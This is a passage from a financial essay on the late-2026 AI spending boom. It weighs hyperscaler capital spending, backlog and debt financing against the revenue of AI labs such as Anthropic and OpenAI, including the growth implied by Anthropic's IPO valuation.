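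OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

Depreciation will also grow. Assuming the earlier split between equipment and buildings, Alphabet's $200 billion of spending in 2026 adds about $30 billion a year in depreciation once everything is running, and the $300 billion it expects to spend in 2027 adds another $45 billion. Its operating income is now about $162 billion a year. Some depreciation will end as older equipment becomes fully depreciated, but much less than the new spending adds, because Alphabet used to spend far less.

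Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com said AI spending had "only hit Alphabet's cash flow" until this quarter, when it "started showing up in profits too" (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion, below the $43.2 billion analysts expected and slightly below the previous quarter's, even though Google Cloud had a record quarter.

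### How the executives defend the spending

Executives had to defend their plans to already nervous investors on the October earnings calls. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, focused on how customers pay. Under a subscription, a company pays a fixed sum per employee, so Microsoft earns no more when the software does more work. Microsoft is adding usage-based billing, in which customers buy credits that AI agents use up as they work. The number of customers using credits for Copilot, its AI assistant, rose more than 75 percent over the quarter, and credit use on its programming service, GitHub, more than doubled, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

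Nadella argued that this ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". If he's right, AI could draw on the budgets for the work itself, which are much larger than software budgets. Tying spending to value would also help answer Covello's worry about expensive technology replacing cheap labor, because customers would stop paying for agents that cost more than they save. But the reported figures give growth rates for this revenue without a dollar amount, so it's hard to tell how much the growth matters.

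Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that AI also strengthens the company's older business. He said AI had helped search queries grow at their fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported. The advertising figures are less impressive. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months of the year. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. People may be asking Google more questions but clicking on fewer ads per question.

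Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading that day, despite the cloud results. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote that the cloud business had done its job and "the problem is everything else" (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Ives thought investors were wrong to give weak search revenue more weight than the cloud figures. Another optimist, the independent analyst Luke Lango, conceded that Alphabet could no longer pay for its expansion from its own cash, but called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem".

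Over the summer, Amazon said its campuses could earn money for more than 30 years, and Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, as Subhani reports. The land, power supply and cooling can serve several generations of chips, but this saves little because chips account for most of the cost. In the earlier example of a $41 billion campus, extending the life of the buildings and power infrastructure from 20 years to 30 lowers the yearly required revenue by about $160 million, or less than 2 percent.

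### Shortages and backlog

Cloud companies also say they could sell more if they had more data centers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google was already rushing to build capacity for a growing queue of customers in October 2025. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) credited "strong demand for AI infrastructure" for much of the cloud unit's 82 percent growth, and the unit was growing even faster by October. If a shortage of data centers is limiting sales, current revenue understates demand, and part of any revenue gap would reflect the time it takes to build them.

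A shortage only shows that demand exceeds supply at today's prices. Customers who fear being left without chips may reserve more than they need. An AI company spending its investors' money can also prolong a shortage for years by paying prices its own sales don't cover. So the shortage is good evidence that the new data centers will fill up, but weaker evidence that they will earn a normal return once many more are built.

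Backlog, which accountants call the remaining performance obligation, is a firmer measure of demand because it counts signed contracts. It is the value of contracted sales that a company has not yet delivered or counted as revenue.

| Company | Backlog in September 2026 | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (business customers) | $677 billion | about $391 billion | 73% |
| Alphabet | $567.7 billion | $155 billion | about 270% |

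Alphabet's earlier figure covers only Google Cloud, so its true growth was probably somewhat lower. Its backlog now equals more than four and a half years of Google Cloud revenue at the current rate. Together, the two companies have contracts worth more than $1.2 trillion, so it is hard to argue that they are building only in the hope that customers will come.

But a contract is worth only what the customer can pay. Suppose an AI company agrees to buy $100 billion of computing over five years, or $20 billion a year, and its sales leave only $10 billion a year after other costs. It must raise the other $10 billion a year from investors. The cloud company's backlog is $100 billion whether or not the customer has raised that money.

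For this reason, investors want to know how much of the backlog OpenAI and Anthropic owe. Microsoft gave only the total in its October release. OpenAI paid $10 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $40 billion, so its share of the backlog is unlikely to be small. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that $16.8 billion of its backlog, or about 3 percent, comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic.

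The same filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Alphabet has therefore promised to pay its suppliers considerably more than its customers have promised to pay it. The comparison is a little unfair, since advertising brings in most of Alphabet's revenue and never appears in backlog. But if a large cloud customer failed to pay, Alphabet would still owe its suppliers.

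Optimists reply that AI companies can still raise money, as Anthropic did in November with the largest stock-market listing ever, in the middle of the selloff. They also argue that if one customer drops out while others are waiting, the cloud company can rent the same chips to the next in line. That argument works for a single failure, but less well if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay because AI revenue in general had disappointed, since the line of waiting customers would probably shrink too.

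### Whether the shares became cheap

The optimists' last argument is about price. Investors often use the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. If a share costs $200 and analysts forecast a profit of $8 per share, the ratio is 25. If a year later the price has risen to $240 but the forecast has risen to $12, the ratio is only 20, so investors are paying less for each dollar of expected profit.

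Across the American market, forward price-to-earnings ratios fell over the past year because profit forecasts rose, according to the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as summarized in the Chinese business press by Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). This counts in the optimists' favor, because in a typical bubble prices rise faster than profits. Croucher notes that the European Central Bank, though worried about the boom, also accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. Microsoft beat expectations in October, but Alphabet fell short on both revenue and adjusted profit, for the first time in almost four years.

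The table uses Nvidia to show how far the selloff went. It divides the company's approximate market value by $261 billion, or four times its latest quarterly profit. The market values are calculated from the losses reported on November 5, and the last row assumes the shares began the week of November 16 at about their November 5 price.

| Date (2026) | Nvidia's market value | Ratio to current profit |
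|---|---|---|
| October record | about $5.9 trillion | about 23 |
| November 5 | about $4.5 trillion | about 17 |
| November 20 | about $3.5 trillion | about 13 |

These ratios use current profit, so the forward ratios were even lower if Nvidia's profit grows as the company expects. A ratio of 13 is very low for a company whose revenue has doubled in a year. The ratio didn't stay that low, because part of the fall came from the crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, whom the board reinstated on November 23.

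High interest rates make a low price-to-profit ratio less of a bargain. A share priced at 20 times profit earns 5 percent of its price each year, about what a ten-year US government bond pays without the risk. At 13 times profit, it earns 7.7 percent. The market as a whole was not cheap in mid-November, even if Nvidia was. The Federal Reserve found that the S&P 500's ratio was still above its long-run median, and that the extra return investors could expect from shares over safe bonds was still near the low end of its historical range.

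A low ratio also makes a stock cheap only if profits hold up. If Nvidia's profit fell by half, a ratio of 13 would become 26 even if the share price didn't change. Companies that sell equipment often look cheapest near the top of a boom, when their profits are highest and investors already expect them to fall. Optimists can fairly reply that analysts have raised their forecasts all year, and that anyone who sold because the forecasts looked too high missed large gains. But Nvidia's profits depend directly on its customers' capital spending. Alphabet still plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026, so next year's profits look fairly safe. Profits after that depend on whether Nvidia's customers earn enough from the chips to keep buying more.

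## The argument that the danger lies in the financing and not in AI

A third group thinks AI can succeed while many of the people who paid for it lose money. They accept that customers want AI but worry about who financed the data centers, on what terms, and how fast.

The European Central Bank warned in November that a debt-fueled boom could end in overbuilding, wasted capital and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the world economy, Croucher reports. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, went further in June, saying an AI bust could disrupt credit markets about as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Richard Saperstein, the chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, is more hopeful and thinks slower spending would make the boom last longer.

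### How the terms decide who loses

Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, describe two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips to the same customers. One borrows at 7 percent and the other at 15 percent, so on $1 billion of debt the second pays $80 million more in interest each year.

That difference could decide whether the $41 billion campus in the earlier example survives. If its owner must pay investors 7 percent a year on the whole cost, the campus needs about $8.6 billion in annual revenue. At 15 percent, it needs about $10.9 billion. If customers pay $9.5 billion, an owner paying 7 percent makes money, but one paying 15 percent can't pay its investors in full, even with the same chips and prices.

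### The telecom precedent

Croucher's precedent is the American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and traces both to changes in technology and regulation. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, just as internet use was taking off. Forecasts of the market became highly uncertain and proved badly wrong.

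Many companies built for the same customers. A telecom consultant told Charles Gerena, who wrote about the bust for the Richmond Fed, that companies in Washington, D.C., were laying fiber-optic cable next to what others had laid a month earlier. They dug up so many streets that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches. Investment in the internet and telecommunications peaked at 1.1 percent of American GDP, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026).

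When the expected traffic failed to arrive, companies had far more fiber than they could sell. Prices plummeted, and lenders pulled back. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written early in the bust, put the industry's debt at $650 billion and reported that $14 billion of telecom bonds had already defaulted that year. Those bonds were only about 2 percent of the debt, but many more failures soon followed. In August 2001, PBS's *Boom and Bust* reported on the auction of property from Winstar, a bankrupt internet provider, and called its failure one of hundreds in the industry.

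Demand eventually caught up and the networks were used, although many of the companies that built them were gone. Bankruptcy wipes out the owners and some of the lenders, but the cable stays in the ground. A new owner who pays a fraction of the construction cost can charge low prices and still make a profit.

AI resembles telecom in its uncertain forecasts and in the number of rivals building for the same customers, though the AI boom is much bigger, at about 3.6 percent of GDP. But fiber lasts for decades, so it could sit unused until demand grew, while chips last only a few years. If the $41 billion campus failed after two years and a new owner bought it for half its original cost, the chips would have three years left. The new owner would still need about $6.9 billion a year to earn 10 percent, only about a quarter less than the first owner needed. With fiber, halving the price would cut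 the amount needed each year almost in half. If AI demand arrives five years late, the buildings and power lines will still be useful, but someone will have to buy new chips.

The builders also differ, since many telecom companies were young and needed borrowed money to survive, while Microsoft and Alphabet each earn well over $100 billion a year. If either has built too much, it would probably have several years of poor profits, with shareholders bearing most of the loss. The telecom comparison fits companies such as CoreWeave much better, because they borrow to build and have no search engine or office software to support them if the price of renting computing power falls.

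### The ECB's comparison with two earlier bubbles

On November 18 the ECB wrote that the rapid move to borrowing had "historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". The dotcom bubble was the rise in internet shares that ended in 2000. Subprime mortgages were home loans to people with weak credit, and losses on them set off the financial crisis of 2008. Maria Leonor Puga and ECB colleagues (2026) make the detailed argument in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, compares five of their points with 2008. The ECB does not go as far as calling AI a bubble, according to Colliander (2026) in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

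**Hidden obligations.** In December 2007, Citigroup said it would take back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had kept off its balance sheet. Hyperscalers now promise to rent data centers that other companies own, and the owners borrow against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, companies don't record such a lease as debt until the data center goes into use. The ECB calls these promises "debt-like in economic terms" and counts more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies. The parallel is close because in both cases a company's published debt understates what it may have to pay. But Citigroup's vehicles depended on short-term loans that lenders could quickly refuse to renew. Leases appear on the books one at a time as data centers open, so trouble would build more slowly.

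Chipmakers often finance the companies that buy their chips, and this circular revenue makes it hard to tell how much customers would buy with their own money. Subprime had no close equivalent, but in the telecom boom equipment makers also lent heavily to the young companies that bought from them.

**Doubtful credit ratings.** Before 2008, rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage bonds that later failed, and investors believed the grades. Today, spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have widened relative to those of other companies with the same ratings, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB thinks investors may consider the ratings too generous. The parallel is weak, because investors who demand extra interest are already allowing for some of the risk. The volume of new bonds may also explain part of the change. Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European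 Parliament on November 6 that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, but that euro area investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly.

A company that sells a 20-year bond to buy chips may still owe the whole sum long after it has scrapped them. Telecom companies were better off in this respect, because their cables could outlast the debt. The danger for AI companies is real, but it is nearly the reverse of what happened in 2008, when financial companies used short-term loans to pay for long-lived mortgages and failed when lenders wanted their money back. Holders of a 20-year bond can't demand early repayment just because they are nervous.

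Investment funds and hedge funds own large amounts of AI shares, some bought with borrowed money. Colliander reports that the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July when its leveraged AI bets went wrong, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Kitson (2026) notes in *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* that trouble could spread to banks, because they get much of their own funding from such institutions.

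The ECB's evidence suggests the damage to banks would be much smaller than in 2008. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says a correction in AI assets would have no material direct effect on banks. In May, the ECB had estimated the effects of a shock to private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and insurers. Euro-area pension funds could lose 5 to 6 percent of their assets and insurers about 4 percent, but banks would lose at most 1.3 percent of their capital, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone*.

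Private credit in North America is about as large in dollars as subprime lending was in 2006. But the economy has grown, so the Catalan newspaper Ara estimates that a collapse would do about half as much direct damage relative to GDP. The ECB also says that these lenders owe little and that most of their money is long-term.

The comparison with the dotcom era rests partly on new share listings. ECB staff expect American companies to raise about $212 billion from new listings in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Relative to GDP, that would exceed the dotcom peak, and Colliander notes that such waves have often coincided with market peaks. But SpaceX and Anthropic, two of this year's largest listings, have substantial businesses, while many dotcom companies went public with little revenue.

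The financing of AI looks more like the telecom boom than subprime lending. Creditors and shareholders could suffer heavy losses, but the published evidence gives less support to the Bank for International Settlements' warning of another financial crisis like that of 2008.

### The case for slower spending

Saperstein told Reuters that a slowdown would "extend the cycle over a longer time period" and free up cash at the hyperscalers. A company that expects to bring in $220 billion in cash next year and plans to raise its capital spending from $200 billion to $300 billion would have free cash flow of minus $80 billion. If it kept spending at $200 billion, free cash flow would be $20 billion, and it wouldn't need to borrow. The improvement is immediate because most of next year's revenue will come from data centers the company has already paid for. Profit would improve much less at first because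 depreciation on the older chips continues.

Slowing down costs the company income in later years. By the earlier formula, the $100 billion of data centers it did not build would have brought in about $21 billion a year after electricity costs if they had earned a normal return. If they would have earned much less, the company is better off without them.

Slower spending also gives the industry's revenue more time to catch up. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will likely invest nearly $800 billion this year and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. If they held spending at $800 billion a year, they would save $800 billion over those four years, and the new data centers would need about $180 billion less in revenue each year. The companies could also buy some of their chips later, when the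 same money would buy more computing.

Ed Yardeni, a longtime market analyst, thinks the outside limits already imposed by investors' doubts, electricity shortages and political opposition are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Scarce money could force companies to choose better projects. But Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep borrowing and spending, so the slowdown would fall mostly on weaker companies and protect the strongest builders without shrinking their plans much.

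The wider economy could benefit too. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, told clients in October that a slower buildout would ease inflation and some of the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. Lower rates would reduce the revenue each new data center needs to earn. Capital Economics, another forecaster, expects an AI pullback to slow American growth without causing a recession, but only if demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Capital Economics thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, would suffer more.

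### Why one company can't easily slow down alone

A company that cuts data center spending before its rivals do can lose profit, even if all of them would earn more by cutting together. Suppose two cloud companies compete for customers worth $100 billion a year in profit before the cost of data centers. Each can spend $20 billion or $40 billion a year on data centers. If they spend the same amount, they split the $100 billion equally. If one spends more, it gets $75 billion and its rival gets $25 billion. The table shows one company's profit after paying for its data centers.

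| | Rival spends $20 billion | Rival spends $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $20 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Company spends $40 billion | $35 billion | $10 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $5 billion more by spending $40 billion. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend $40 billion and earn $10 billion each, although each would earn $30 billion if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't agree to build less, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly limiting supply.

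The example assumes that building data centers only moves customers from one company to another. If new data centers also attract new customers, heavy spending may be worthwhile for both companies. Building probably has both effects in practice, since cloud companies are short of capacity but also compete for the same large AI customers.

Amazon, Meta and Google shares rose on November 4, when investors expected new limits on data centers. The rise gave some support to the idea that the companies are trapped into building because any that stopped alone would lose customers. A legal limit would restrain them all at once, so none would lose customers by obeying it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the whole market rose that day and fell heavily the next.

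Contracts also make it hard to stop spending. Alphabet can slow new projects, but it still has to pay for what it has ordered from suppliers and build enough capacity to serve the customers who have signed.

### How the other two camps reply

Pessimists can reply that a slowdown would expose weak demand. AI companies pay for some of their computing with investors' money. If investors become more careful, those companies may rent less, and cloud revenue could fall just as the bills for earlier data centers come due. Slower building would then reduce the losses but not prevent them. It would also hurt suppliers immediately. Nvidia has made large commitments to its own suppliers because it expects sales to keep growing fast, so a slowdown could end the boom for Nvidia even if it extended the boom for Alphabet.

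Optimists make the opposite objection, that a company loses the market to its rivals if it slows down. Google Cloud couldn't have doubled its revenue in a year without new data centers, and customers who can't get computing from one supplier will look for it elsewhere. Some may sign contracts that keep them away for years. This objection is strong if one company slows down alone but much weaker if all of them do, because scarce computing would keep rents high and existing data centers would earn more.

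Some restraint may come from suppliers. Croucher reports that Nvidia, which has helped some customers pay for data centers, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. That would slow customers who depend on Nvidia's help, but companies that can borrow on their own credit could keep building.

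## How much AI revenue there is and how fast it grows

Tomasz Tunguz used annual AI revenue of about $48 billion in one of his two calculations and $150 billion in the other. Estimates vary this much because some count what customers pay the AI labs, which develop the models, while others count what cloud companies earn, much of it from the labs. "A year's revenue" can also mean either sales over the past twelve months or one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The best evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic released it on October 26, 2026, and an amended version a week later.

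### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026). These figures are actual sales for full calendar years. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Dollars added |
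|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $0.6 billion |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.05 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

The latest quarter's figure, which has not yet been audited, comes from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figure for late 2025 is the year's total minus the other three quarters.

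Revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but growth had slowed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when some of Anthropic's models were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and expects growth to pick up again. The table gives that forecast some support, since growth also dropped to 48 percent in late 2025 before the two fastest quarters shown. But growing by 131 percent is much harder from $17 billion in revenue than from $2 billion.

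Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 makes its business look much weaker than it was. Most of the loss came from bonds that convert into Anthropic's shares. When the company's value rises, those bonds become worth more, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss, which excludes this, was $693 million. Over the same six months, the business generated $3.93 billion in cash and spent only $482 million on long-lived assets (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so its free cash flow was positive, unlike that of most of the companies building data centers.

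Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, because of two unusual costs. It spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and recorded $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding the donations and employees' stock pay, its operating profit fell from 19 to 15 cents per dollar of sales (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

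Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Its revenue that year was only 63 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in $2.08 for each dollar of computing, so computing used about 48 percent of revenue.

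Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, divides Anthropic's computing spending in the first half into $2.4 billion for answering customers' requests and $9.7 billion for research and future models. Tully's quarterly figures allow for only about $10 billion of computing, so the $9.7 billion is probably the total for both. Either way, Anthropic spends much more on building its next models than on running its current ones. It could cut research if it ran short of money, but its models might then fall behind its rivals'.

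Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Earlier counts were lower because they covered fewer contracts. One covered seven deals worth $630 billion, and Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount.

Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. In June, its backlog was $10.8 billion, about two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can stop with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

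### OpenAI, and the trouble with run rates

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter to $10 billion. The operating loss grew to about $10.9 billion, according to the Japanese business site GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue that quarter.

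The same article puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion. A run rate is the revenue from a short recent period, often a month, projected over a full year. When sales are growing fast, it can be far higher than the company's actual revenue in any year so far.

| Company and period | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | a full year's sales | $4.59 billion |
| Anthropic, October 2025 to September 2026 | a full year's sales | about $35 billion |
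| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | a quarter's sales times four | $68 billion |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | run rate | $65 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | a full year's sales | $13.07 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | a quarter's sales times four | $40 billion |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | run rate | about $50 billion |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's July run rate. Anthropic sold almost 70 percent more than OpenAI in the third quarter, so comparing Anthropic's $35 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that OpenAI is bigger. A run rate also assumes that customers will keep paying at the latest pace, but Anthropic's customers are mostly free to stop.

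OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which adds that the company was nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter. Even without further growth, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 percent more than in the third, but that increase would come entirely from growth before October. Pessimists could reasonably treat the flat run rate as the most worrying revenue figure of the autumn, although it had been flat for only two months and OpenAI had already recovered from one slow spell in 2026.

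### How the same dollar is counted twice

Suppose a law firm pays an AI lab $100 for help with contracts, and the lab pays a cloud company $50 of that for computing. The lab correctly reports $100 of revenue, and the cloud company correctly reports $50. An analyst who adds the two gets $150 of AI revenue, and adding what the cloud company spends on Nvidia's chips raises the total further, even though the law firm paid only $100.

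OpenAI collected about $10 billion from customers in the third quarter and happened to pay Microsoft about the same amount. Adding the two companies' AI sales would give about $20 billion for that quarter, twice what OpenAI's customers paid. Since the payments to Microsoft used up what OpenAI collected, it needed investors' money to pay its staff and all its other suppliers.

Sales through a middleman cause a similar problem. Some businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a selling cost. If a business pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while another lab could count only the $80 it receives. Futurum Group warns that this makes Anthropic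 hard to compare with most software companies. The full price is still the right measure of what customers pay, as long as nobody adds the cloud company's $20 again.

Lab revenue can also understate what final customers spend on AI products. If a software company buys $60 of Claude and sells its own product for $100, the final customer pays $100 but the lab reports $60. If the software company charges only $40 to win customers, the lab's $60 overstates customer spending, and the software company's investors cover the $20 difference.

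### What final customers pay

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined sales of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is close to a minimum for what customers pay for AI, since it leaves out every other company that sells AI.

The rest of AI revenue is hard to measure because the big cloud companies' revenue combines AI with other business, and Meta earns its return on AI mostly through advertising. Oracle and Amazon rent computing to both labs and ordinary businesses, so their cloud revenue has the same double-counting problem as Microsoft's.

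Growth in Google's and Microsoft's cloud revenue helps set an upper limit on what final customers pay for AI. Their combined annualized cloud revenue rose by $121 billion in a year. OpenAI accounts for roughly $20 billion of that increase, because it paid Microsoft a little under $17 billion in all of 2025 and now pays at a rate of $40 billion a year. Counting the remaining $100 billion as AI sales to final customers greatly overstates these two companies' share, because it includes ordinary cloud business, rent paid by Anthropic and Google's sales of chip systems. But the calculation also leaves out Amazon, Oracle and many smaller sellers, as well as any AI sales that Google and Microsoft already had a year ago. If these errors roughly cancel, final customers pay at most about $210 billion a year for AI.

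A defensible range for AI revenue in autumn 2026 is therefore $110 billion to $210 billion a year. Tunguz's estimate of $150 billion is near the middle. The lower end is much more certain than the upper end, which could be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

### How fast revenue must grow to repay the spending

By the earlier formula, the $1.15 trillion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in 2025 or planned for 2026 requires about $264 billion a year in revenue. If three-quarters of the spending was for AI, that portion requires about $200 billion a year.

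Anthropic spent 48 percent of its second-quarter revenue on computing, which supports the earlier assumption that about half of customers' money reaches the data centers. At that share, customers would have to pay about $400 billion a year, or about $530 billion if all the spending was for AI. Since a large data center takes about two years to build, most of this capacity should be running by the end of 2028. The table shows how fast customers' payments must grow each year until then.

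| What customers pay now | Growth needed to reach $400 billion | Growth needed to reach $530 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 91% a year | 120% a year |
| $150 billion | 63% a year | 88% a year |
| $210 billion | 38% a year | 59% a year |

Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing much faster than this. Their combined revenue was $17.7 billion in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 their yearly rate was six times that. From the second quarter to the third, their combined revenue rose about 47 percent. If payments stand at $150 billion now and grow 47 percent in each of the next two quarters, they will reach about $324 billion by spring 2027, most of the way to $400 billion. Two quarters of such growth would greatly weaken the pessimists' case against the spending so far.

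But OpenAI has stopped growing for the moment, while the companies are still spending. If they and SpaceX kept spending $828 billion a year for five years, with three-quarters of it for AI, customers would have to pay about $1.4 trillion a year by the end of that period to repay the AI spending. Reaching that from $150 billion would take growth of about 57 percent a year. The spending so far looks repayable if growth slows but does not stop, while repaying future spending would require very fast growth to continue from a much larger base.

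The table also doesn't account for revenue arriving late. If customers pay only $250 billion in 2028 and $400 billion in 2030, the owners will have lost two years of full earnings on chips that last about five, and they will need more than $400 billion in the remaining years to earn a normal return.

### The growth that Anthropic's listing price assumes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed at $97 a day later, but Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) reported a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion.

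The two reports evidently use different share counts. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue to employees and others who have a right to them. Dividing each value by its price gives about 18 billion shares for the fully diluted count and 13.4 billion for the other. On the larger count, the first day's close valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. The larger count is better here because future profits must be shared among all those owners.

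The growth that a price implies depends on what investors will pay for the company's profits later. If they want a return of *r* a year for *n* years, the company's value must rise accordingly, and its profit must justify the new value:

revenue needed = value today × (1 + r)^n / (price-to-earnings ratio × profit margin)

For investors to earn 10 percent a year on a $1.5 trillion valuation, Anthropic must be worth about $2.2 trillion in four years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it must earn about $88 billion a year after tax. The revenue needed to earn that depends on its profit margin.

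| Profit margin after tax | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed from $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $586 billion | 71% a year |
| 20% | $439 billion | 60% a year |
| 30% | $293 billion | 44% a year |

The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its valuation by private investors, then $965 billion. If the revenue needed rises in proportion to the valuation, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require $540 billion to $700 billion, or growth of 68 to 79 percent a year. PitchBook assumed that Anthropic would keep 40 to 50 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Kahn's figures suggest that it kept about 85 cents in the first half of 2026, so PitchBook's estimate of the revenue needed may be too high. But Anthropic still has to pay for research out of that 85 cents, and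 research uses most of its computing.

These rates are far below Anthropic's recent growth. Growth of 60 percent a year is only about 12.5 percent a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in its slowest recent quarter. Since the summer, the company's valuation had risen about as fast as its revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put the $965 billion valuation at roughly 22 times annualized revenue, and $1.5 trillion is also about 22 times the third quarter's annualized revenue.

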